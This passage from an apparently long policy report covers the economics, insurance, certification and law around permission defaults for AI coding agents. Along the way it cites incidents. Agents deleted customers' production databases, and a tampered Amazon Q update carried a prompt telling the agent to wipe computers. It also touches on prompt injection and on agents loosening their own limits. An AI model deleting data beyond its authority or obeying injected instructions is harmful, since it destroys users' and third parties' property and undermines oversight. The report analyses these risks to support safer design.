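Those companies had suffered the breach themselves, whereas the maker of an agent is like a software supplier whose product has a flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a supplier's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product. Shares fell further when the supplier had no fix ready, and also when its market was competitive. This supports the argument that competition can strengthen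 the incentive for safety.

A 0.6% fall in Replit's $3 billion valuation would be $18 million, which is thousands of times Lemkin's likely refund and would be a powerful incentive. That percentage may not apply to Replit, though, because the study covered established companies in the early 2000s, while Replit had no public share price and its valuation tripled within a year. Investors in a company growing several-fold each year may care much less about one flaw.

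Research on customers helps explain why Lemkin stayed. *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) followed a retailer's customers after a breach. Customers spent less through the affected sales channel, but some moved to the retailer's other channels instead of leaving, and its best customers cut their spending least. Heavy users of a coding agent may be just as forgiving. They suffer more of its accidents because they use it more, but they also gain the most from it.

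### How large is the maker's share?

No maker has published what an incident cost it, so any estimate is partly guesswork. The figures in the table leave out engineering work and customers put off by the news. Lemkin's time is valued at $150 an hour, and his refund is assumed to have covered the $607 and one month of the $25 plan. The other assumptions are that PocketOS and its customers lost $100,000, that PocketOS paid Cursor $500 a month, and that the developer in the Claude Code case lost $20,000 of work and paid Anthropic $100 a month.

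| Case | Total loss | Cost to the maker | Maker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, if Lemkin lost 10 hours | $1,500 | $632 | 42% |
| Replit, if Lemkin lost 100 hours | $15,000 | $632 | 4% |
| Cursor, if PocketOS stayed | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Cursor, if PocketOS left for a year | $100,000 | $6,000 | 6% |
| Claude Code, if the developer stayed | $20,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Claude Code, if the developer left for a year | $20,000 | $1,200 | 6% |

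Including engineering work could raise Replit's share to well over 100%. If ten engineers at $5,000 a week each spent one week on the new databases, the work cost Replit $50,000, more than three times the higher estimate of Lemkin's loss. But the work also protected every other customer from the same accident and made Replit easier to sell to businesses. SaaStr had said a single shared database was not secure enough for any serious commercial app. Much of the $50,000 was therefore an investment that Replit might have made anyway, though probably later.

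Most victims don't have Lemkin's audience, so their incidents are less likely to become famous. Suppose that, out of ten equally damaging incidents, one becomes famous and the maker bears 40% of the loss from it, but only 1% of the loss from each of the other nine. The maker then bears 4.9% of the total loss. If five of the ten became famous, it would bear 20.5%.

The best guess seems to be that makers bear around 5% of the cost of harm to customers, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. In the earlier example, which uses invented costs, competition stops a maker from adding a worthwhile safeguard when its share is between 3.75% and 15%. The estimate is near the bottom of that range, where even a company without rivals would have little reason to add the safeguard.

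The estimate may be too low, because it leaves out customers who never signed up. After the deletion, SaaStr advised businesses to use such tools for prototypes and less important applications until they improved. A company that follows this advice may spend less on agents for years, and it wouldn't appear in any list of cancellations. But that caution hurts careful sellers as well as careless ones, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

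Replit and Railway controlled the systems that held the data, and within days both made deletion reversible or impossible without slowing anyone's work. Stricter approval rules would have inconvenienced every user, and no maker is known to have introduced them because of any of these deletions.

### Normalization of deviance

When risky behaviour causes no disaster, people may come to see it as safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on a cold January morning in 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. All seven crew members died. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for this damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, so NASA gradually came to treat it as an acceptable risk.

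Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Companies know they can't fully trust a model's output, but they give agents more access each time nothing goes wrong. They then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

A short calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that bypass mode causes a disaster once in 1,000 sessions and a 50% chance that it never does. If the true risk is one in 1,000, the developer still has a 90% chance of getting through 100 sessions without trouble. After 100 safe sessions, the developer should therefore lower the probability that the mode is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%, but many people would feel far more reassured than that.

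A maker has much better evidence than any one user. In a million sessions, a risk of one in 1,000 would cause about 1,000 disasters, and the maker would probably hear about some of them. Loosening a default after millions of uneventful sessions can therefore be sensible. This reasoning works for common accidents, such as deleting the wrong branch, but it works badly for attacks, because one tampered update can reach every user on the same day and an attacker can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. Amazon's customers had no warning in the months before July 2025 that an official update would carry instructions to wipe their computers.

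The Amazon case resembles NASA's damaged seals more closely than an uneventful year does, because a safeguard visibly failed but happened to hurt nobody. NASA mistakenly treated such failures as proof that the system could tolerate them.

Simon Willison predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security". He repeated the prediction in August when he discussed Anthropic's new default, and said he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidental deletions.

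None of these incidents meets that description. PocketOS's loss was an accident at one small company, which got its data back. The attack on Hugging Face was more alarming, but OpenAI was testing the agents involved, and no attacker had hijacked a customer's tool. The Amazon and Nx attacks were closer to what Willison had in mind, but they happened in 2025, and the Amazon attack did no damage. A serious theft may also have happened without anyone tracing it to an agent.

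If 2026 ends without such a disaster, the makers' safeguards may deserve some of the credit. But that would not prove the agents safe, since the space shuttle completed 24 missions before the Challenger disaster.

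## Do business customers and insurers make safety pay?

A large company is better placed than anyone else to make safety profitable for the maker of a coding agent, because it has security staff who can test the agent and it can refuse to sign a contract until the maker adds the safety features it wants.

Larger customers also raise the maker's share of the loss. In the earlier example, a business with 25 programmers on a $100 plan cost the maker $30,000 in sales by leaving for a year, or 15% of a $200,000 loss. With a customer that has 2,500 programmers, the maker can expect to lose the same amount if there is only a 1% chance that the customer leaves. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss in sales is $300,000, which is more than the incident cost the customer. But incidents at large companies may also be more expensive. If this one cost $10 million, that $300,000 would be only 3% of the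 loss.

### What makers have built for large customers

Anthropic lets a company override its developers' settings. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, an administrator can turn off bypass mode, stop Claude Code from reading certain files and make it ignore developers' own permission rules. An administrator who doesn't trust the automatic reviewer can also turn off auto mode. OpenAI's Codex has a similar policy file, which covers permissions and the sandbox. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* helps companies write both kinds of file.

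GitHub added a control of this kind in June 2026. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* explains that administrators can stop Copilot from skipping approval prompts in Visual Studio Code and on the command line. Bypass Approvals had been available in the editor for three months before employers got this way to forbid it.

Anthropic gave large customers extra time to prepare for its new default, but by November only those with the configuration for health data were exempt. That suggests legal duties may influence a maker's choice of default more than contract size does.

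Anthropic is still strengthening these controls. In late October, it made Claude Code's file tools ask before editing the local copy of a company's policy, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen its own limits. But on November 9, it began letting extensions that the agent writes for itself turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes, even in companies that have locked down network access. A company's bans still apply to what those extensions do.

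### Personal accounts and small firms

Only companies on Team and Enterprise plans can have Anthropic deliver their policy to developers over the internet. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, each session receives the policy of the organisation that owns the login, so a developer who works on a company project through a personal account doesn't receive the company's policy. Some of the company's automated jobs don't receive it either, because they use keys from Anthropic's developer console, and those keys belong to a separate organisation.

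Anthropic describes these settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that their employer doesn't manage, users can get around them without administrator rights. A company can close most of these gaps by installing the policy on each machine, requiring developers to log in through its own organisation and blocking other Anthropic accounts on its network. These steps require control over the machines and the network, which a small firm may not have if its staff use their own laptops.

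GitHub's control covers people who get Copilot through their company's Business or Enterprise account, so it presumably doesn't cover a developer's personal subscription. Individual customers have no administrator to forbid bypass mode. Having none is reasonable when only their own files are at risk, but less so when the laptop also holds a client's passwords.

Small customers benefit when a maker builds a safeguard into the product everyone uses. For example, Claude Code's reviewer has the same basic rules against leaking passwords on every plan. But a switch that forbids bypass mode protects only the companies that turn it on.

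### What large buyers have asked for

There is little public evidence on how corporate buyers weigh security against capability and price, and most of it comes from the sellers. Moras wrote in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that 70% of the Fortune 500 use Cursor. Cursor had only just obtained its first certificate for how its agents behave, so most of these companies probably started using it without one, although they could already see a more general report on how Cursor protects data.

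Cost has clearly changed some buyers' behaviour. Forrester's report that some businesses had cut back on Claude Code blamed the bills, not accidents.

Some large companies imposed strict limits and then wanted relief from them. Gomes and McPeak contrast the 40% of actions blocked at some of Cursor's business customers with the 7% of Auto-review chats that include an interruption. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of chats. If a chat contains 20 actions and each has a 40% chance of being blocked, practically every chat will contain a block. The old rules may therefore have been more disruptive than the comparison suggests. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many of the blocks at these customers prevented harm.

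Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode to stop its engineers bypassing every check. Since mid-May, the automatic reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. False blocks alone could explain nearly all of that figure, though Anthropic cites it as evidence that the reviewer is useful. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block.

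Companies also use administrative controls to loosen permissions. Garner Health used managed settings to turn on auto mode for all its staff and no longer relies on hand-written lists of permitted commands. At Adobe, a team responsible for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries runs its agents in auto mode and has engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic picked these examples, but they show that a large company may prefer fewer permission prompts.

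### How insurance could put a price on permissions

An insurer could help customers judge safety, because it sees claims from thousands of them. The hypothetical safeguard discussed earlier prevents $400 of expected loss per customer each year: $220 to the customer, $160 to strangers and $20 to the maker. An insurer that covered the customer's own losses and the customer's liability to strangers could charge up to $380 a year less if the agent had the safeguard. The customer would then be willing to pay the maker an extra $60 for it. Insurance could give the customer a reason to care about strangers' losses, but only if strangers could make the customer pay for them.

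To set the right discount, the insurer has to know how much the safeguard helps. Suppose it lowers the yearly risk of an incident from 0.5% to 0.3%. With 1,000 customers in each group, the insurer would expect five claims from those without the safeguard and three from those with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, it would expect 50 and 30, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But makers change their agents every few weeks, so a year of claims would mostly come from versions that people no longer use.

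Insurers don't yet have this kind of evidence. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that losses caused by AI are hard to price because there are few past claims. Sasha Romanosky, who studies cybersecurity and insurance at RAND, added that the AI industry is still learning what security controls its models need.

Insurers also worry that one model could cause losses at many organisations at once. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 0.3% risk, an insurer can expect about 30 claims a year and will rarely see more than 50. If there is instead a 0.3% chance that one tampered update harms all 10,000, the average is still 30, but the insurer will face either no claims or 10,000, so it would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge more for the cover.

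### Which losses insurers exclude

Until recently, most commercial policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered some AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) compares this to twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, and it defines generative AI to include systems that create code. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk, the office's parent company, expected insurers to adopt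 the exclusions quickly. In July, Carrier Management (2026) quoted a lawyer who saw more insurers applying to regulators to use the exclusions, but a Verisk executive who had helped write them didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurer Berkley had gone further in 2025, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors.

Insurers also have reasons not to exclude AI. Customers use it throughout their businesses and may prefer a rival's policy that covers it. An insurer could charge extra for the risk instead of refusing to cover it, which would do more to reward safety.

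The general liability exclusions probably make little difference to a company that loses a database, because standard general liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property. Two other kinds of policy matter more for coding agents. The law firm Fenwick explains that cyber policies could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and that policies for technology companies could cover liability for software errors.

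Reports conflict on whether insurers are withdrawing this cover. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, not adding exclusions. But *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many companies have lost cover for AI, and quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most haven't bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if existing cover looks inadequate. Both accounts could be right if insurers are treating cyber policies differently from other kinds.

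Even without an exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover an agent's mistake. Insurers wrote most of these policies for security events such as break-ins, but an agent can do damage with access the company gave it. Salangsang (2026) uses the PocketOS case to raise this question in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* In that case, an agent used a genuine access token without an attacker being involved. A company might therefore be covered if prompt injection leads its agent to delete a database, but not if the agent deletes it in an overeager attempt to help.

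### Policies written for agents

Some insurers are starting to fill this gap. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that goes on sale on January 1, 2027. It covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval, even without an attacker. It can also cover the usage charges when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

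This wording may encourage customers to set clear limits on their agents. If a company runs its agents in bypass mode, there are no required approvals for them to skip, and the company may struggle to prove what it had authorised. But Cowbell did not mention a discount for stricter permission settings in its announcement, and no insurer is known to offer one.

The startup Harbor comes closest to linking insurance with permissions. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would pay for harmful actions it failed to block, so it would have a direct financial reason to miss fewer of them. It would also have to avoid blocking too many harmless actions, or customers would leave.

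Insurance can also weaken the pressure on makers to improve safety. A customer whose insurer repays a $20,000 loss has less reason to drop the agent that caused it. If the insurer covers a runaway agent's usage charges, the maker may keep that revenue. The maker has a reason to improve the agent only if the insurer charges its users a higher premium than users of other agents, requires safer settings or recovers the money from the maker.

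### Who certifies the agents?

A certificate could help customers who can't test an agent themselves. In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched one for AI agents, AIUC-1. Lovable, whose agent builds whole applications, was the first coding platform to obtain it. Gustafsson (2026) says in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* that the process covered 75 risks and 51 requirements, with new tests every quarter.

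Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that the certification's requirements include sandboxing, human oversight and the protection of passwords. Customers who use a certified agent also get insurance, through Lloyd's of London, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. Stan writes that Lovable wanted to win over the departments that approve purchases, so at least one maker thought proof of safety would help it sell to businesses.

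Cursor obtained the certificate in August 2026. The audit firm Schellman reviewed Cursor's controls, and evaluators tested its agents in several thousand scenarios. AIUC's other auditors include Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation.

Moras says the evaluators tested Cursor in "a representative enterprise configuration", with safeguards such as company rules and Auto-review. A freelancer who hasn't set up rules may therefore have less protection than the certificate suggests. A certificate shows only that a product passed, so it can't help a buyer choose between two certified agents. Cursor offers a report with detailed results, but few small firms have anyone who could interpret it.

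The scheme also has conflicts of interest. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The maker chooses its auditor and which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated.

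AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is an advantage over an ordinary certificate, but only if AIUC bears enough of the risk. Suppose it earned $50,000 from certifying a weak agent, and the weakness added $30,000 to its expected insurance claims. It would still make $20,000 by issuing the certificate, and more if other insurers paid most of the claims.

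Outside oversight could make the scheme more credible. AIUC accredits its own auditors. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, governs the widely used SOC 2 reports on companies' security controls. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations partnered in October to certify AI systems and agents. An established professional body may hold auditors to a higher standard, although the maker could still look for the least demanding auditor.

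### Which customers does the market protect?

The market rewards safety most clearly when a customer has many programmers, manages their machines and employs people who can check a maker's claims. Makers have built controls for these customers because the controls help them win contracts. But these customers can check whether bypass mode is off much more easily than how often the reviewer misses a harmful action, so makers have more reason to add switches than to improve the reviewer.

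Small firms get some of the same controls but often lack the staff to use them. Insurance for agents may eventually help these firms most, since an insurer could check the agents for them. But insurance won't reward safer agents until premiums depend on how an agent behaves. Individuals mostly get whatever defaults the maker chooses.

The market does least for people who never chose the agent. When PocketOS lost its database, the people whose car bookings disappeared weren't its customers. They couldn't have demanded a safer setting from PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic, and a better insurance policy for PocketOS would have helped them only if it covered their losses too.

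## What do law and agreements between companies add?

Suppose a coding agent deletes a small firm's production database. The firm has only an old backup and spends $100,000 rebuilding its records. It has paid the agent's maker $500 a month for more than a year. How much of the loss could the firm make the maker pay?

### What the contracts allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the firm could recover at most the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, or $6,000. The cap also covers claims for negligence and product liability, and it applies even if Anthropic could have foreseen the damage. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise that it is free of errors.

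The firm might not get even the $6,000, because Anthropic lists lost data among the indirect losses it won't pay for. The firm could argue that a deleted database is a direct loss, but a Cursor customer can't. The *Master Services Agreement*, the business contract from Cursor's maker, Anysphere, excludes lost data "whether direct or indirect" and makes customers responsible for their own backups.

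A founder on a personal plan is worse off. Anthropic applies its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) to Claude Code on individual plans, and these cap its liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* set the same cap. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, set the cap at twelve months' fees or $100. For businesses, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement capped liability at twelve months' fees, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same figure for a more recent version.

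| Contract | Monthly fee | Most the maker would owe | Share of a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor, business | $500 | $6,000 | 6% |
| OpenAI, individual | $100 | $1,200 | 1.2% |
| Anthropic or Cursor, individual | $100 | $600 | 0.6% |

If the firm recovered the full $6,000 and also cancelled for a year, the maker would lose $12,000, equal to 12% of the loss. That is below the 15% share that a maker in the earlier example must exceed to adopt the safeguard whatever its rivals do.

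Cursor's business contract and OpenAI's 2025 agreement remove the liability cap for gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, so one missed command would hardly qualify. A large customer can also negotiate a higher cap, because Anysphere's order form overrides its standard terms, but a firm that pays $500 a month has little bargaining power.

### Who answers for the agent's actions?

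Makers also use contracts to make users responsible for what an agent does. Anthropic's individual users accept responsibility for all "Actions", a term that covers software manipulation and system interactions, and acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, require users of "dots and related agentic features" to set appropriate limits and review the agent's actions. OpenAI doesn't say whether these features include Codex, and its separate clause on Codex deals only with licences for the code Codex writes.

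Anysphere has the most specific clause. A customer who enables a Cursor feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation" assumes all the risks, including data loss. This seems to cover Auto-review, because a model does the checking. But Auto-review is now the default for new users, so someone who never changed the setting could argue that they never enabled it.

Automatic review would otherwise give users a better case for blaming the maker, but these clauses weaken that case. They also conflict with makers' sales claim that automatic review lets users avoid checking every action.

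Strangers never accepted these terms, so the caps don't bind them. However, Anthropic's individual users promise to cover its losses from claims connected with their use of the service. OpenAI asks the same of businesses that use its individual terms. If a stranger sued the maker, the maker could therefore try to recover its losses from the user, though it would recover little if the user couldn't pay.

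Contracts can also make safety harder to measure. Anysphere forbids business customers to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" its service, which could deter a customer from planting harmful actions to find out how many the reviewer misses. Its rule on benchmarks is reasonable: customers may share results only if they include what others need to repeat the tests.

### The EU's new liability rules

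European law will soon override such caps for some victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and a contract can't remove that liability. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a defect in Anthropic's model caused Cursor to do damage, the victim might be able to claim against both companies.

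The EU Product Liability Directive originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed the date to December 8. Member states had until December 9 to pass the necessary laws. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

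None of this helps the small firm, because only natural persons can claim compensation. A freelancer is a natural person, but their claim would probably fail too, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if its owner also uses it privately. The Directive does cover other property used for both work and leisure, such as a laptop.

A hobbyist whose agent deletes family photographs could claim compensation under the Directive, unless a backup restores them at no cost. Stolen passwords wouldn't support a claim by themselves, because the Directive separates the destruction of data from leaks. Losing a car booking wouldn't support one either, because the loss is purely financial.

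The rules are strict for those who can claim. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, and the European Union gives the example of someone operating machinery with "a lack of concentration". A programmer who clicks "yes" to the fiftieth prompt is in a very similar position. A warning can't make a defective product safe, so a maker couldn't rely on having told users to check every action. A court can also consider that a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could apply to an automatic reviewer.

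Victims would also get help with proof. Once a claim looks plausible, the maker may have to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its internal figures on missed actions. If the victim shows that a defect is likely but the case is too technical to prove fully, the court can presume the defect, though the maker can try to rebut that presumption. The maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. Makers that publish their reviewers' miss rates would struggle to use this defence, and Reed Smith notes that Finland won't allow it.

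But a miss doesn't prove that the product is defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a maker could argue that nobody expects a reviewer to catch everything.

Makers of coding agents can't rely for long on having released their products before the deadline. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A change from user approval to automatic review might qualify if it made the agent more dangerous.

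The Directive's effect on makers' incentives depends on how much of the damage falls on private individuals. If their lost data and property made up 5% of all losses from coding agents, full compensation would raise the makers' share of the total by at most five percentage points. Contracts would still determine who bears business losses, which include all the best-known deletions.

### A legal duty to choose a secure default

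Of these rules, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating permission defaults. It requires makers to supply products in a "secure by default configuration" where their risk assessment shows this is relevant. The Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, so it almost certainly covers an agent that a company sells to Europeans to install on their computers. It may not cover a cloud agent that customers use only through a web browser.

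According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), this requirement applies from December 11, 2027. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) says that products already on sale by then are generally exempt unless their makers substantially modify them later. A company that breaks the Act's main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. For a maker with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €250 million, far more than any maker is known to have lost over a deleted database.

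The Act doesn't say what makes an agent's default secure, such as whether a sandbox must be on or whether an automatic reviewer is enough without one. Technical standards should eventually help makers answer such questions, but they are late. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) describes a proposed two-month delay to their drafting deadlines. The Act's own dates were still unchanged in September. A regulator might ask why Claude Code leaves its sandbox off by default when Codex and Cursor turn theirs on. Anthropic could answer that its reviewer reduces the risk in another way, and the regulator would then need good evidence about how often the reviewer fails.

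Reporting duties started earlier, on September 11, 2026, and cover older products too. Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

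The malicious prompt in Amazon Q would probably have triggered these duties, so Amazon couldn't have waited for a journalist to reveal it. The deletion of PocketOS's database is a harder case because no attacker was involved. Cursor could argue that its product made a mistake but nobody breached its security. If regulators accept that argument, companies will have to disclose attacks on agents but not most overeager actions.

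The Act also strengthens the liability rules. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. From late 2027, a maker could therefore have to pay both a fine and compensation to private individuals for an insecure default.

### Could the firm sue in the United States?

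An American firm would start with a claim under its contract, but the contract's cap on liability would limit what it could recover. The firm might instead claim negligence, arguing that a careful maker would have made the agent ask before deleting a live database. It would have to prove that the maker owed it a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the loss. The maker would point to the old backup and to any access token that allowed more than the task needed.

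The economic loss rule is a further obstacle to both negligence and product liability claims. In most states, someone who has lost only money, without injury or damage to other property, usually has to rely on the contract. It is uncertain whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The rule also makes it hard for strangers to sue, because people who lose a booking or a day's sales have usually lost only money.

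American courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot app. That case concerned a teenager's death, so the claimant didn't have to show that lost data counts as property damage.

No American court is known to have decided who pays when a coding agent destroys a customer's data. PocketOS is not known to have sued anyone over its lost database. In the best-known case about a coding assistant, programmers sued GitHub in 2022 over the copying of their code. A firm that loses $100,000 under a contract that caps liability at $6,000 may never sue, because the legal fees could easily exceed what it could win. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts also require private arbitration for most disputes, so even a successful claim might not set a precedent for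 other victims.

### State laws aimed at catastrophes

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

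Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

An ordinary coding-agent failure would fall far below the threshold in California's SB 53. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The small firm's loss would have to be 10,000 times larger to reach $1 billion. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Reportable incidents also include a loss of control that injures someone and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape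 monitoring, but deleting the wrong database would not fit either description.

New York and Illinois target the same kind of severe risk, so they are unlikely to treat the deletion differently. An attack that reached many customers through their coding agents might meet California's threshold. If a tampered update cost 10,000 customers $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but lawyers could still dispute whether the attack was one of the listed dangers.

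These laws may affect coding agents indirectly, because a developer that has to build a system for detecting and reporting severe incidents could also use it for smaller ones. But the laws don't require developers to do this or to tell buyers how often their reviewers fail.

### Standards and official advice

NIST, the American standards agency, has begun work that deals more directly with permissions. In January 2026 its AI centre asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor what they can access. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Another part of NIST began a project on how organisations should identify agents and decide what to authorise them to do. NIST can't fine a company that ignores its standards, but large customers could write them into contracts, and a court could use them as evidence of what a careful maker does.

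In 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries urged software makers to ship products that are secure by default, without extra configuration or cost. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, they suggested replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing a safe setting.

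Codex follows this advice fairly closely, since a user has to choose to leave its sandbox. A Copilot worktree session does the opposite, with neither prompts nor a sandbox by default. The advice is voluntary, and it doesn't settle whether a person or a model should approve an action.

### What rivals have agreed to do together

Makers already share some tests and information. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, arranges for its members to share information about threats and weaknesses. That information could help makers block a prompt-injection attack that works against several agents. Neither arrangement sets common default permissions for agents.

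Many agents connect to outside tools through a shared technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI later adopted. A tool's supplier can label it as read-only or potentially destructive, and the agent's software can use the label to decide whether to ask the user for permission. But a malicious supplier can label a dangerous tool as harmless, so an agent can't rely on the labels alone.

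The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on November 9, 2026, is broader. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could warn one maker about an attack on another's agent, but each company can still choose its own defaults.

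In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation instead of promises. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures concern the development of powerful models. Outside tests could include an agent's permission system, but only if the law required it or the testers chose to include it.

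David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026). The term describes established companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competitors. Companies with thousands of employees can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. But the plan would also slow the largest companies, and Anthropic has already delayed its own training without any such law. Both the theory of regulatory capture and the theory that rivals force each other to cut safety predict that makers will welcome rules that bind everyone. The details of the law would help distinguish the two, because duties that grew with a company's size and the risk of its models would give established companies less protection from new rivals.

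### How competition law limits agreements

In the earlier table of two makers' profits, each maker does better if both adopt the safeguard than if neither does. They could sign a contract to adopt it, but competition law makes that risky, because an agreement that every agent must ask before running a command would stop makers from competing on something customers care about.

American courts are wary of the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price for projects. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful. Courts would probably also reject a safety defence from companies that privately agreed to slow their coding agents down.

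Companies can also collude to provide too little protection. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Makers of coding agents could do something similar by agreeing on a weak reviewer as the industry standard and promising not to offer a better one.

Other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Makers can share details of attacks, publish a common test or write a voluntary standard that is open to everyone, as long as they don't use this work to exclude rivals or exchange plans for prices and products. A common test could give buyers a safety score for comparing agents, which they now lack. Makers would then compete on safety as well as speed. A government can also require every maker to include a safeguard, so that no maker gains an advantage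 by leaving it out and the makers don't need a private agreement.

### What could regulation make worse?

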